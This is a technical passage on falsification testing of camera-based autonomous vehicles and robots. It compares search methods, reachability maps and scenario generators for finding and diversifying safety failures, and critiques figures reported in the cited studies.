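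Pham and colleagues did 300 runs with the neuron guide for each of three setups (camera alone, lidar alone and both sensors together), and another 300 with the second guide and both sensors. They had to slow the simulator to a fifth of normal speed to record neuron activity. With both sensors and the neuron guide, the median recall was 0.6, so in half of the runs Apollo detected at most 60% of the obstacles on average. Pham and colleagues interpret this as six out of ten obstacles missed, which contradicts their own definition of recall. Apollo detected cars in a median of 80% of frames but pedestrians in only 30%.

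They continued selected runs for up to 45 seconds to see whether the errors had consequences. Of the 1,200 runs, 11 ended badly, eight of them in collisions. Because they continued only some of the runs, these counts don't give a failure rate. In one collision, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road. It hit nothing when a pedestrian of normal height replaced the deer.

In another case, Apollo detected a pedestrian in 45% of frames during the four seconds before the crash, and did so reliably only in the last half second. The one-second detection rule might count this intermittent detection as a pass unless it also specifies how long each detection must last.

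### Reusing part of a run

Changing an obstacle at the end of a track has no effect on the images the car sees at the start. Elimelech and colleagues use this to save simulation time. Their search stores complete runs in a tree and works as follows:

1. Simulate one scenario and store every step.
2. Choose a stored scenario, usually one in which the car came close to a collision, but in a fifth of cases one that helps explore new scenarios.
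3. Move some of its obstacles.
4. Keep the part of the old run in which the camera images stay the same, and simulate only the rest.
5. Store the result and repeat until the car collides.

The experiments used a simulated car that steers around three obstacles on a winding track. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning received images of 100 × 50 pixels. Each method ran 20 times with different seeds, and each run ended when the method found its first collision.

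| Method | Average scenarios tried | Average images processed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic algorithm | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree search, random choices | 135 | 7,192 |
| Tree search, full version | 89 | 4,524 |

The genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best scenarios of each generation, needed at least as many scenarios as random testing. Bayesian optimisation needed about a third fewer, but the user first had to fix the number of obstacles and describe each position by its distance along the track and its closeness to the right-hand edge, because ordinary coordinates would have included places off the track.

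The averages are uncertain because each covers only 20 trials. In random testing, the number of attempts before the first failure has a standard deviation about as large as its mean, so the mean of 182 has a standard error of about 41. If the other methods vary as much relative to their means, the advantage of Bayesian optimisation is only 1.2 standard errors, and that of the full tree search is about two. The saving from reusing partial runs is more certain, because it follows from how the method works. Reuse requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, and it saves nothing for parameters such as the sun's height, which change the first image.

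### Generated scenarios and small test spaces

Since 2023, much research has turned to generative models trained on traffic data or text to produce scenarios. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies and found no standard measures for comparing the scenarios. In a falsifier, a generative model can supply the starting scenarios, including ones with different numbers of road users, but the search still needs a requirement and a score to refine them.

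When the test space is as small as the eight camera faults in Suh and colleagues' robot-arm experiments, the engineer can try every combination and needs no search.

### Choosing a method

The pedestrian crossing has five continuous parameters and three discrete ones with 48 combinations. The 500 random runs will test each combination about ten times, so a covering array would add nothing. If many of those runs have identical scores, the engineer should repair the score before searching. Otherwise, the cross-entropy method is a good choice for the remaining 500 runs, because a run takes only 40 seconds and the method handles both kinds of parameter. It can begin with the 25 lowest-scoring random runs and continue in ten rounds of 50, with ten scenarios in each round drawn from the original distribution.

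If a run took 20 minutes, only 36 runs would fit in the same 12 hours, and Bayesian optimisation over the continuous parameters would make more sense. The limits in the table are rules of thumb.

| Method | Parameters | Cost per run | Shape of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | Discrete, up to a few hundred combinations | Up to about a minute | Any |
| Covering array | Many discrete parameters with few values each | Any, if the budget allows tens to hundreds of runs | Any, including pass or fail |
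| Simulated annealing | Up to about 10, continuous | Up to about a minute | Slopes towards failure, with few dips |
| Cross-entropy method | Up to about 20, continuous or discrete | Up to a few minutes with parallel simulators | Uneven, but generally lower near failures |
| Bayesian optimisation | Up to about 10, continuous | Many minutes or hours | Smooth |
| Multi-armed bandit | Continuous or discrete, with effects that don't depend on combinations | Up to about a minute | Flat, if failures are fairly common |
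| Reinforcement learning | Long sequences of decisions during a run | Seconds or less | Informative throughout the run |
| Tree search with partial runs | Objects that come into view at different times | Minutes, if the simulator can restore its state | Roughly reflects the distance to a failure |

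## Searching with a model of the vehicle's motion

Engineers usually know far more about how a vehicle moves than about how its camera network responds to an image. A plant model describes the vehicle's motion with equations that calculate its next state from its current state, the command it receives and any disturbance, such as a gust of wind.

A black-box search has to run a scenario to find out whether it fails. With a plant model, a search can also work backwards from the unsafe states, calculating which states lead to them, then which states lead to those, and so on. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. With the brakes assumed on the setup sheet, it needs 16.8 m to stop. If the gap is shorter than that when the software commands braking, the car will hit the pedestrian whatever the network outputs, and no simulation is needed to show this.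 At larger gaps the outcome depends on the software, so those are the states to test with images.

### Comparing ideal and worst-case perception

Compositional falsification (Dreossi et al., 2017) analyses the vehicle and its camera network separately, then tests them together. It requires only a motion simulation in which the tester can overwrite the network's output.

1. Run the vehicle from many starting states with ideal perception, so that the controller always receives the correct answer.
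2. Repeat the runs with a network that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting states that pass with ideal perception and fail with the wrong answers. Dreossi and colleagues call this set the region of uncertainty.
4. Render images for those states only, and look for ones that the real network misreads.
5. Run the complete system with the misread images. If no run fails, narrow the region and return to step 4.

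The region of uncertainty is $U^+\setminus U^-$, where $U^+$ is the set of starting states that pass with ideal perception and $U^-$ is the set that pass with a network that is always wrong. Starting states outside $U^+$ fail even with a perfect network, so the problem is likely in the brakes or the planner. The 40 checking runs on the pedestrian setup sheet use the same two extremes of perception.

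The method's main example is a vehicle with an emergency braking system approaching a stationary car. The starting speed ranges from 0 to 40 mph and the starting gap from 0 to 60 m. Radar measures the gap up to 30 m. Beyond that, only the camera network can warn the system, so a misread image can matter only if the starting gap is more than 30 m. Steps 1 and 2 involve only the starting speed and gap, whereas a colour image of 1,000 × 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers.

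Dreossi and colleagues placed a car on a picture of a desert road and varied its distance, its sideways position and the brightness to find images that would be misread. They ran two image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 such images. AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road. They then interpolated between the results to get a quick approximation of each network. On 300 further images, the approximation differed from AlexNet in 8.7% of cases and from Inception-v3 in 17.3%. This is accurate enough to suggest where to look, but each predicted misreading still has to be checked on the real network.

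These results are from the full runs with AlexNet. The gap must stay above zero, so the robustness is the smallest gap, in metres.

| Starting speed | Starting gap | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 |

The failing runs used dark images with the other car in the middle of the road. Moving that car to one side, where AlexNet recognised it, raised the robustness of the 27 mph run from −23.86 to 9.09. Speed and gap were the same in both runs, so the misreading caused the failure. Dreossi and colleagues classify the misreadings in the last three rows as benign because the car still stopped in time.

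A robustness of −24.60 means that the simulated car continued for almost 25 m through the obstacle, so it doesn't measure how hard the impact was. Dreossi and colleagues don't explain why a start at 25 mph fails from 40 m but passes from 45 m, which is odd because a car starting at 45 m reaches the 40 m mark less than half a second later. The braking in their model is very weak. Even with a perfect network, a car starting 4.88 m from the obstacle at 4 mph hits it, although stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of only 0.33 m/s². With ordinary brakes, the region of uncertainty would probably be much smaller.

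In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues searched directly for images that made a small network miss a cow on the road, without using the two extremes. The network had classified 95% of its validation images correctly. Most of the misclassified images they found still led to a collision in closed loop.

Testing only the two extremes can miss failures. A car steering around an obstacle may pass safely on the right if the network is always correct, and safely on the left if it always makes the same mistake, but hit the obstacle if the network alternates between the two answers. To find such a failure, the search has to choose the perception error separately at each step.

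### A game between the environment and the controller

Yang and Ozay treat falsification as a game between the controller, which has to keep the vehicle safe, and the environment, which has to make the controller fail. The search chooses the environment's moves, which are disturbances and sensor errors. It uses a model of the vehicle's motion but no information about the controller's internal workings, although it can send the controller any observation and record the command that comes back.

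1. Start with the unsafe states and add every state from which disturbances alone can force a failure against any controller. These states are lost, and together they form the first target.
2. Look for an observation that is dangerous whatever the controller does. For every possible command, at least one true state that fits the observation must lead into the target.
3. Send that observation to the controller and record its command.
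4. Calculate all true states that fit the observation and from which this command leads into the target. They become the new target.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the target contains an allowed starting state. Then run the system forwards from there, using the chosen observations in reverse order.

In symbols, $x$ is the true state, $y$ an observation, $u$ a command, $w$ a disturbance, $f$ the plant model and $\pi$ the unknown controller. The expression $x\sim y$ means that sensor error could turn state $x$ into observation $y$. If $X_k$ is the current target, steps 2 and 4 are

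$$Y_{k+1}=\{y:\ \text{for every } u \text{ there are } x\sim y \text{ and } w \text{ with } f(x,u,w)\in X_k\},$$

$$X_{k+1}=\{x\sim y_{k+1}:\ \text{there is a } w \text{ with } f(x,\pi(y_{k+1}),w)\in X_k\}.$$

The observation $y_{k+1}$ is the one the search picks from $Y_{k+1}$.

In Yang and Ozay's driving experiment, a car approaches a parked truck and has to pass it on either side without slowing down. To clear the truck, the car must be more than 1.5 m from the centre line. Its observed position can be wrong by up to 17 cm at each step. The car can steer up to 18 cm sideways per step and a disturbance can push it back 1 cm, so against the worst disturbance it gains at most 17 cm per step, or 1.36 m in eight steps. If the car is within 14 cm of the centre line eight steps before the truck, no controller can get it clear against that disturbance.

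The table continues backwards from there. The network's answers are assumed for the example.

| Steps before the truck | Observed position | Network's answer | True positions that lead to a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Any | Any | Up to 14 cm to either side of the centre |
| 9 | At the centre | Full right | 3 to 17 cm left of the centre |
| 10 | 5 cm left of the centre | Full left | 0 to 12 cm right of the centre |

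Ten steps before the truck, a car slightly to the right of the centre appears to be slightly to the left and steers left. One step later it is on the left, but it appears to be at the centre and steers right. That brings it back to the middle too late to pass the truck on either side.

The choice of observation affects how far back the search can go. If the car had appeared to be 15 cm left of the centre in the last row, the dangerous positions would have been a strip only 2 cm wide, and the search might have run out of targets a few steps later. Yang and Ozay use a compromise between the observation closest to the allowed starting area and one near the middle of the suitable range. If no observation is dangerous for every command, they split the commands into smaller ranges and look for an observation that is dangerous for every command in one range. They then check whether the controller's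 actual command falls within that range.

The search usually needs one controller output per backward step, so its set calculations are no harder for a large network than for a small one.

This kind of failure tends to occur at the boundary where the controller switches from one decision to another, such as from passing on the left to passing on the right. Yang and Ozay point out that a controller with no memory almost inevitably has such a boundary when it must go around an obstacle. The boundary is a good place for testers to look for failures, even without the full method.

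### Replacing image noise with a shift in position

Yang and Ozay treat the camera and network as one block that takes the vehicle's position as input, because a camera image has too many dimensions to use directly in these calculations and no simple equation links it to the vehicle's position. To create a perception error, they leave the vehicle where it is but give the network an image taken from a slightly different position.

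They justify this with a proof that assumes the camera is smooth, meaning that moving it by a distance $\delta$ changes the image by at most $L\delta$ for some constant $L$. If the sensor can add any noise up to size $\varepsilon$, then noise alone could produce the same image as any shift up to $\varepsilon/L$.

Yang and Ozay acknowledge in a footnote that real cameras rarely satisfy the smoothness assumption. When a camera moves by a millimetre, a pixel at the edge of the red truck can jump from red to grey. The network can receive the shifted image, because the simulator has drawn it, but the proof doesn't show that sensor noise would ever produce that image at the car's true position.

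The shift also affects what a failure means. The network may process the shifted image correctly and give the right command for that position. The failure then shows that the system can't tolerate a position error of 17 cm, and the engineer still has to determine what could cause such an error on the road.

In the truck experiment, the CARLA simulator produced the images, and one network converted them directly into steering commands. The network's input had 3,072 numbers, but the search varied only the sideways and forward shift. The search found a crash in about 41 seconds, of which the backward calculation took 39.4. Yang and Ozay report a failing run of 28 steps, which doesn't match their printed speed of 1.5 m per step. At that speed, a car starting from the farthest allowed point, 30 m away, would reach the truck in about 20 steps.

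Another example, which doesn't involve a camera, shows how specific such a failure can be. Two self-driving cars approach an intersection, and each gives priority to the one that can cross sooner. Each car estimates its own position more precisely than the other's. Dozens of random simulations produced no collision, but the search found one in about 29 minutes. It placed both cars at the same distance from the intersection and at the same speed, and chose the estimation errors so that each car estimated that it was ahead, which led both to accelerate and collide.

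### How much the search gains over random runs

Yang and Ozay randomly generated 18 problems in which a vehicle had to reach a target without hitting rectangular obstacles. Eleven problems had two state dimensions, five had six, and two had ten. The controllers received noisy position data, not images, so these results don't measure how well the shift in camera position works.

In 11 of the 18 problems, the search found a failure that started from an allowed state. In the other seven, the failing run it found started outside the allowed set. Random simulations from these starting states produced six failures in 180 runs, only four of them in the 11 problems with an allowed starting state.

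The searches took about 5.5 hours in total and the 180 random runs about 91 hours, so an average search took less time than a single simulation. The simulations took so long partly because the controllers had to solve a slow optimisation problem at every step. A faster controller would make random runs more competitive.

Yang and Ozay ran S-TaLiRo, a black-box falsification tool, on eight other test cases, and it found a failure in one. They call this comparison unfair, and the budgets were also very uneven. For the two cars at the intersection, S-TaLiRo completed only 50 runs in almost 13 hours. Yang and Ozay didn't run it on the camera example, so there is no black-box result to compare with the 41 seconds.

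### Mapping every state that leads off the runway

The searches described so far look for individual failing runs. Chakraborty and Bansal instead calculate which starting states across a whole section of runway lead TaxiNet, the camera-steered aircraft, to fail. This set is called a backward reachable tube.

1. Choose 101 values each for the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. This makes a grid of 1,030,301 states.
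2. Render one image at each state, pass it to the network and record the resulting steering command.
3. Give each state a value equal to its distance from the runway's edge, which is $10-|p|$ for an aircraft $p$ metres from the centreline.
4. Use the plant model to calculate where the recorded command takes the aircraft a moment later. If the value there is lower, copy it back to the current state.
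5. Repeat step 4 until the calculation covers the chosen length of time. States with a value of zero or less lead off the runway.

An aircraft 9 m from the centreline, for example, starts with a value of 1 m. If its steering takes it to a state with a value of −0.3 m, its own value becomes −0.3 m. At the end, the value $V$ of each state on the grid approximates the robustness of the run that starts there. The method saves time because runs that pass through the same state share its image.

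Chakraborty and Bansal calculated the same map for an ideal network that always estimates the aircraft's position correctly. If a state leads to failure only with the real network, the failure is due to vision.

Many of these states lie near the edge of the runway with the aircraft pointing outwards, where the camera sees little of the runway and the network's estimates are poor. The failing region is also larger on the right of the centreline than on the left. The camera is on the right wing, so it has a wider view of the runway when the aircraft is on the left.

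The map for morning runs starting 110 m along the runway had an unusually large failing region on the right. Chakraborty and Bansal picked a state from that region, simulated the run and looked at the images. The network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft towards it. When they covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch and repeated the run, the aircraft stayed on the runway.

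They also made a map for nine in the evening and compared individual starting states.

| Start along the runway | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 110 m | Morning | Leaves the runway |
| 110 m | Morning, marking covered | Stays on the runway |
| 110 m | Night | Stays on the runway |
| 190 m | Morning | Stays on the runway |
| 190 m | Night | Leaves the runway |

At 110 m, darkness hides the marking that misleads the network. To check this, Chakraborty and Bansal blended the bright morning version of the marking into the night image at different strengths. The error in the estimated position fell as the marking became darker. At 190 m, the aircraft starts near the left edge, and in the dark the network can't detect the centreline. Testing only by day or only by night would have missed one of these failures.

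### When the map is worth its cost

The map took about 6.5 hours to compute, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. Random testing needs an average of 145 runs to find the runway-marking failure. At six seconds a run, that takes about 15 minutes, so random testing finds the first failure much sooner. In 6.5 hours, it would complete 3,900 runs and find the same failure about 27 times.

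Because the map is complete, it shows how far each failing region extends and where the aircraft is safe, and an engineer can lay the morning map over the night map to see what changed. A few dozen random failures scattered over three dimensions would not provide this information.

Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate run from each of about 100,000 grid states would take 67.5 days. At six seconds each, 100,000 runs would take only seven days. The printed number of states is probably missing a zero, because 67.5 days is enough for about 970,000 runs, which is close to the actual size of the grid. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) support this in a follow-up paper, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, where they estimate about 70 days for a million six-second runs. The follow-up also prints the aircraft's equations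 of motion with the sine and cosine in the right places.

### An indoor robot with five state dimensions

Chakraborty and Bansal also applied the method to a wheeled robot that uses a camera to drive through an office. A network takes each image and outputs the next point to drive to. The state is the robot's two-dimensional position, heading, speed and turning rate. The grid had about 24 million states, and the calculation took 6.5 days, six of which were spent on images and network outputs. A run counted as safe only if the robot reached its goal without hitting anything.

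The map led them to several kinds of failure:

- Close to furniture, the robot turned too little and hit the corner of a table or the legs of a chair.
- It tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow for it, such as one between a chair and a table.
- It drove into one particular wall in a hallway. When they gave the wall the colour of another wall, the network chose a sensible point on the floor.
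- It drove into a glass door, through which the camera could see the floor beyond.

They did not calculate an ideal map for this robot, because they assumed that a perfect controller could avoid every obstacle from any free position. But a moving robot needs some distance to stop, so some of the failures closest to the furniture may have been unavoidable.

### What limits these methods

Each added dimension multiplies the number of grid states. Adding one more quantity with 101 values to the TaxiNet map would increase the time from 6.5 hours to about 27 days. Yang and Ozay's method avoids a grid but needs linear or nearly linear equations. Their implementation handles up to about four dimensions with general flat-sided shapes (polytopes) and ten or more with a simpler, symmetric kind (zonotopes).

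If the true equations are more complicated, Yang and Ozay replace the difficult terms, such as air resistance, with an unknown value between fixed limits. The backward step then accepts a state only if the environment can force the failure for every value within those limits. A failure found with the simplified equations is therefore also a failure with the full equations, but wider limits make failures harder to find.

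Yang and Ozay's method and the runway map also assume that the controller has no memory, so the same image always produces the same command. Driving software often tracks a pedestrian over many frames and may keep braking after the detector briefly loses them. A map with one command per state can't represent this. In the truck example, a controller that remembered its decision to pass on the right might not have switched back and forth.

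Each map also describes a fixed environment. Changing the time of day or the runway requires new images, and any moving object, such as another aircraft, adds its position to the state.

The grid also introduces errors. Neighbouring TaxiNet states are 22 cm apart across the runway, 1.5 m apart along it and 0.56 degrees apart in heading. If the network misreads images only within an area smaller than this spacing, the grid can miss those errors. States between grid points get interpolated values, so a state near the edge of a failing region may be wrongly marked as safe or failing. The map does not prove safety, and an engineer should confirm any important failure by simulating the full run.

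### Replacing the grid with a learned map

The 2024 paper by Chakraborty and colleagues extends the method beyond a single environment. It replaces the table of grid values with a neural network that takes the aircraft's state, the time of day and the cloud cover, and returns the value $V$. Training penalises the network wherever its values violate the equation that links each state to the next. A single network covers morning, evening and night, each with clear and overcast skies.

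The learned map took about 15 hours, including two hours of training, compared with an estimated 19 hours for a grid over the same conditions. The saving is small because both methods spend most of their time on images. It should be larger in higher dimensions, where a grid needs far more states, but this experiment doesn't test that.

The main failures matched those found with the earlier grid. Cloud cover made little difference, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to a step that averages neighbouring pixels before the image reaches the network. In the evening, the aircraft's own shadow fell across the runway but did little harm.

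They also compared the learned map with the steering network's errors at individual states, which an open-loop test measures. The aircraft recovered and stayed on the runway from some states with large errors, but left the runway from some states where the error was small at first.

The new method still assumes a controller without memory. It also needs a separate map network for each runway, because training one for all five runways was unstable. The calculation covers ten seconds, so slow failures can count as safe. An aircraft that drifts outwards at a constant two degrees from the centreline takes 57 seconds to leave the runway. The map network can also be wrong about states that were not in its training data, so rerunning individual failures is just as important as with a grid.

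### Using a map for the pedestrian crossing

For the pedestrian crossing, the state must include at least the car's distance from the crossing point, its speed and how far the pedestrian has walked. With 41 values for each, the grid has 68,921 states. If the camera takes ten images a second, a 12-second run has 120 images, and the 40 seconds needed for the run come to about a third of a second per image. At that rate, producing one image for each state in the map would take about 6.4 hours.

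That map would cover one walking speed, one height of the sun and one combination of clothing and parked car. Mapping all 48 combinations at a single sun height would take almost 13 days. A better approach is to use the cross-entropy search to find a combination that fails, then map only that one to learn the speeds and distances at which the car is in danger.

The paired rule on the setup sheet also depends on how long the software has failed to classify the pedestrian. The engineer can add a timer to the state, as Yang and Ozay do when a vehicle has to reach its target by a deadline. This makes the backward calculation longer but needs no extra images, because the timer doesn't change the camera image. The same approach works for software with memory if the engineer knows what it stores and can describe it with one or two numbers.

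## Getting different failures instead of the same one again

After a falsifier finds one failure, it tends to find similar ones, because it keeps sampling where the score is low, and small variations on the scenario that just failed usually score lowest. An engineer who wants a list of defects to repair has to change what the search rewards and then sort the counterexamples by cause.

### How fifty counterexamples can contain two causes

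Suppose the camera network in the pedestrian crossing has two defects. It misses pedestrians in orange clothing in front of an orange parked car, and it misses pedestrians in dark clothing when the sun is less than 8 degrees above the horizon. Every scene that meets either condition produces a counterexample. With the scenario program's uniform draws, the orange defect affects 1 scene in 16 and the dark-clothing defect affects about 1 in 73.

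A cross-entropy search with 50 runs a round might then draw each round's colours in the proportions found among the ten lowest-scoring scenarios of the previous round.

| Round | Chance of orange on orange | Chance of dark under low sun | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1.4% | 3 orange, 1 dark |
| 2 | 36% | 1.1% | 18 orange |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 28 orange in 28 runs |

Of the ten best scenarios in round 1, counting near misses, six have orange clothing and six have an orange car. Round 2 therefore combines the two in 36% of its draws. Its ten best scenarios all have both, and round 3 draws only that combination. The search reaches its 50th counterexample after 128 runs, and 49 of the 50 are orange failures and one is a dark failure. Even if a fifth of each round, or ten draws, came from the original distribution, those draws would hit the dark defect only about once in seven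 rounds.

### Restarting and excluding what is already known

The simplest remedy is to stop the search once it has found something and send it elsewhere.

1. Search until the first few counterexamples appear.
2. Work out what they share.
3. Add a constraint that rejects scenes with that combination.
4. Restart from the original distribution.
5. Once the defect is repaired, lift the constraint and test the excluded scenes, because they may hide another defect.

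The shape of the excluded region determines which failures the search can still find. A constraint that rejects everything within 10% of the range on either side of the failure, in each of the five continuous parameters, removes only $0.2^5$, or 0.03%, of the space, so the search will find the next copy just outside. Rejecting orange on orange removes 6% of the scenes and every copy of the failure, while rejecting all orange clothing removes 25% of the scenes, along with any other defect that involves it.

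Each restart has to find a first failure again, which can take far more simulations than finding later ones. On a simulated F16 aircraft, the method in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) needed 400 simulations to find one counterexample but only 100 more to find the next 49, because it could reuse its explanation of the violation. If every restart took another 400 simulations, each new failure would take about 200 times as many as one found without restarting. The paper doesn't describe any camera images in this test or report whether the 50 counterexamples differ in cause.

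### Penalising closeness to earlier failures

A penalty discourages copies without forbidding them. If $\rho(x)$ is the robustness of scenario $x$ and $d(x)$ its distance from the nearest earlier failure, the search minimises

$$s(x)=\rho(x)+\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{d(x)}{r}\right),$$

where $r$ is the distance at which the penalty ends and $\lambda$ is its size. Take $\lambda=0.5$ and $r=0.5$. A near-copy with robustness −0.30 at a distance of 0.05 gets a penalty of 0.45 and scores 0.15. A passing scene with robustness 0.10 at a distance of 0.8 gets no penalty and scores 0.10, so the search continues from there. The verdict on each run must still come from $\rho$, since the penalty has just turned a real failure into a positive score.

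Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, measured what this kind of pressure costs. Their method chooses tests for an expensive target system with the help of a cheap substitute, which they call a proxy:

1. Cluster the scenarios tested so far, and keep the candidates that lie far from every cluster or between clusters.
2. Predict how badly each of these would fail, using a network trained on the target's results and corrected with the proxy's.
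3. Group the candidates with a bad prediction into as many clusters as there are tests in the batch, and run the one nearest each centre.
4. Add the results and repeat.

In one of their four tasks, they looked for vehicle-detection failures in KITTI, a collection of real street photographs, using a computer-drawn copy of the scenes as the proxy. This task uses camera images, but the test is open-loop. They also removed parts of the method in turn. The spread score rises with the distance between failing scenarios.

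| Version | Share of tests that failed | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| No novelty step, no clustering | 32% | 0.48 |
| Clustering only | 30% | 0.60 |
| Full method | 24% | 0.78 |
| Novelty step only | 11% | 0.91 |

The full method found a quarter fewer failures, but they were spread much more widely. Searching for novelty alone found two thirds fewer. Parashar and colleagues also say the proxy gives nearly 70% higher coverage of meaningful failure modes, but their table shows 70% more failures (24% of tests against 14%) with practically the same spread.

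The novelty step doesn't always reduce the number of failures found. On nuPlan, a driving benchmark for motion planners, the version without it kept returning to the same failures and found fewer overall than the full method. The full method found failures in 32% of tests, while random testing found them in at most 23%. The paper doesn't describe the nuPlan planner as using camera images.

In a robot-arm task, RT-1-X, a model that follows written instructions, had to pick up a drink can. The search varied the can's position, the clutter around it, the brightness, and the camera's position by up to 2.5 cm. Visual clutter caused most of the failures. The failures formed two main groups, one with the camera shifted left and the other with it shifted right. In both groups, the can stood to the left and far from the robot.

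### Keeping the worst case in each cell

Quality-diversity search looks for the worst scenario of every kind instead of the worst scenario overall.

1. Choose two or three features, such as the sun's height and the clothing colour, and divide them into cells.
2. Run some random scenarios and store the lowest-scoring one in each cell.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, change its scenario slightly and run the result.
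4. Store the new scenario if its cell is empty or if it scores lower than the one already there.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Five bands of sun height and four clothing colours make 20 cells, so each gets 25 of the 500 runs. An orange failure can no longer displace a dark one, because they are in different cells. The main drawback is that many runs go to cells where nothing fails. The orange defect also fills five cells, one for each band of sun height, so the number of failing cells can overstate the number of causes.

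In *DiCriTest*, Chu, Yue and colleagues (2025) use a grid differently, to choose where to test next. Their program makes small changes to promising scenarios until the share of failures among recent tests drops below a threshold. It then moves to untested cells, 80% of the time choosing neighbours of the cells where tests failed most. They tested five agents and don't describe any of them as using camera images. The table shows the number of cells in which each method found failures. MDPFuzz is an earlier fuzzer.

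| Agent | Tests | Random | MDPFuzz | DiCriTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 100,000 | 303 | 98 | 135 |
| Group navigation | 10,000 | 783 | 473 | 645 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,000 | 110 | 123 | 151 |
| CARLA driver, reinforcement learning | 600 | not run | 9 | 42 |
| CARLA driver, imitation learning | 600 | not run | 14 | 67 |

DiCriTest beat MDPFuzz on cells in all five cases. It also found 56% more failures on average, though a 183% gain on one of the CARLA drivers raises that average. The other four gains are between 20% and 31%.

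Random testing did better on variety than the paper's conclusion suggests. For the aircraft system, DiCriTest found 973 failures in 135 cells, about seven per cell. The reported improvement of 172% implies that random testing found about 358 failures, which were spread over 303 cells. Random testing therefore reached more than twice as many failing cells in the same number of tests, with little more than a third as many failures. It would have been the better choice for an engineer who wanted variety and could easily run 100,000 simulations.

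### Separate objectives for separate rules

When a system must satisfy several rules, the falsifier can run a separate search for violations of each one. It computes every rule's score after each run, keeps a separate list of promising scenarios for each rule, and works on the rules in turn. Limiting the runs per rule prevents the problem seen with MORLOT, which spent its time trying to cause a collision and never did. However, dividing 500 runs among five rules leaves only 100 for each.

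*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) defines 19 driving rules, from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to passenger comfort, and tests two driving agents in 227 scenarios. One agent followed a given path with a conventional controller, and the other was trained by reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't describe either as using camera images. A bandit search ran 30 variations of each scenario, or 6,810 runs per agent, which would take about 38 hours at the reported 20 seconds per run.

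The rules separated failures that a collision check alone would have missed. In one scenario, the agent drives straight through an intersection while an oncoming car turns left. During one run, the agent failed to yield and hit the car. In another, it swerved and avoided the collision, but left the drivable area and its lane.

Chang and colleagues also combine the broken rules into one number. A rule with $m$ rules ranked below it has weight $2^m$, and the weights of all broken rules are added. In their example of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. The sum ranks runs by severity but can't always identify the failure, because a run that breaks the top rule and either of the bottom two scores 9. The list of broken rules does identify the failure, and they counted how many different lists occurred. The learned agent produced 350 different lists in 3,000 runs of everyday scenes with a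 pedestrian.

That is far more than the number of defects an engineer should expect. Nearly 98% of those runs broke at least one rule, and the same collision counts twice if the car was slightly over the speed limit in one run and under it in the other. Two defects can also break the same rule, as the orange and dark ones do at the pedestrian crossing, and using separate objectives doesn't distinguish them.

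### Sampling from the distribution of failures

Instead of looking for the lowest score, a program can draw scenarios in proportion to how likely they are among all failures. With $p(x)$ as the probability of a scenario in the real environment, the distribution is

$$p(x\mid \text{failure})=\frac{p(x)}{P_{\text{fail}}}\quad\text{if } \rho(x)<0,\ \text{and 0 otherwise.}$$

A simple sampler starts from a known failure and makes a small random change. If the new scenario passes, the sampler stays where it is. If the new scenario fails, the sampler moves there with probability $\min(1,\,p(\text{new})/p(\text{old}))$. Each step takes one run, and most runs stay close to a failure, so a large share of them fail. However, the sampler can't cross a wide region of passing scenarios. It needs a starting failure in each failing region, or a softer rule that sometimes accepts a near miss.

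Even a perfect sampler returns failures with common causes most often. For the three taxiing defects used to illustrate random testing, 93% of its samples would be darkness failures, and 50 samples would have a 21% chance of including at least one glare failure. This suits an engineer who wants to repair the most frequent causes first.

Diffusion models, which generate data by removing random noise step by step, can learn to draw such samples directly. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained one on recorded traffic and then adjusted it to place one extra vehicle where trouble is likely. The recordings alone are of limited use because in a fifth of them the recording car never moves, and in 30% no other road user starts within 10 m.

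Their reward is 1 if the car under test causes a collision, up to 0.85 for a short time to collision, 0 if the other vehicle is at fault, and −1 for invalid scenes, including crashes within the first second. A penalty keeps the model's placements close to realistic ones. The part that generates roads and other traffic stays frozen, which keeps the roads and traffic varied, but the reward doesn't favour new kinds of collision. They trained the model separately for each of 12 combinations of driving programs, and they don't describe any of these programs as using camera images. Each training batch uses 128 simulated scenes. If each run took 40 seconds, as in the pedestrian crossing example, a batch would take 85 minutes.

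### Models that propose new kinds of scene

All these searches are limited to what their scenario program can generate. If the program contains no ambulance, a search will never produce one, however strongly it favors diversity. Language models can suggest what to add to the program.

*ReGen* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from something the vehicle does, for example changing lanes, and has a language model propose reasons for it, such as an ambulance behind, a slow truck ahead or debris on the road. The program builds a graph of causes and objects, then converts it into a simulation. About 80% of the proposed driving scenes could be built this way, and the rest were never tested.

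ReGen scored 0.23 on a measure of diversity in meaning across the written descriptions of 24 scenes, while asking a language model directly scored at most 0.18. On a measure of diversity in wording, asking the model directly with more randomness scored 0.78 and ReGen scored 0.74. Neither score measures how varied the failures are.

The new scenes didn't lower the collision rate. On the SafeBench driving benchmark, they led to collisions in 77% to 96% of runs, depending on the type of scene, compared with 70% to 95% for ChatScene, an earlier language-model method. It's unclear from the paper whether the driving policies in this test used camera images.

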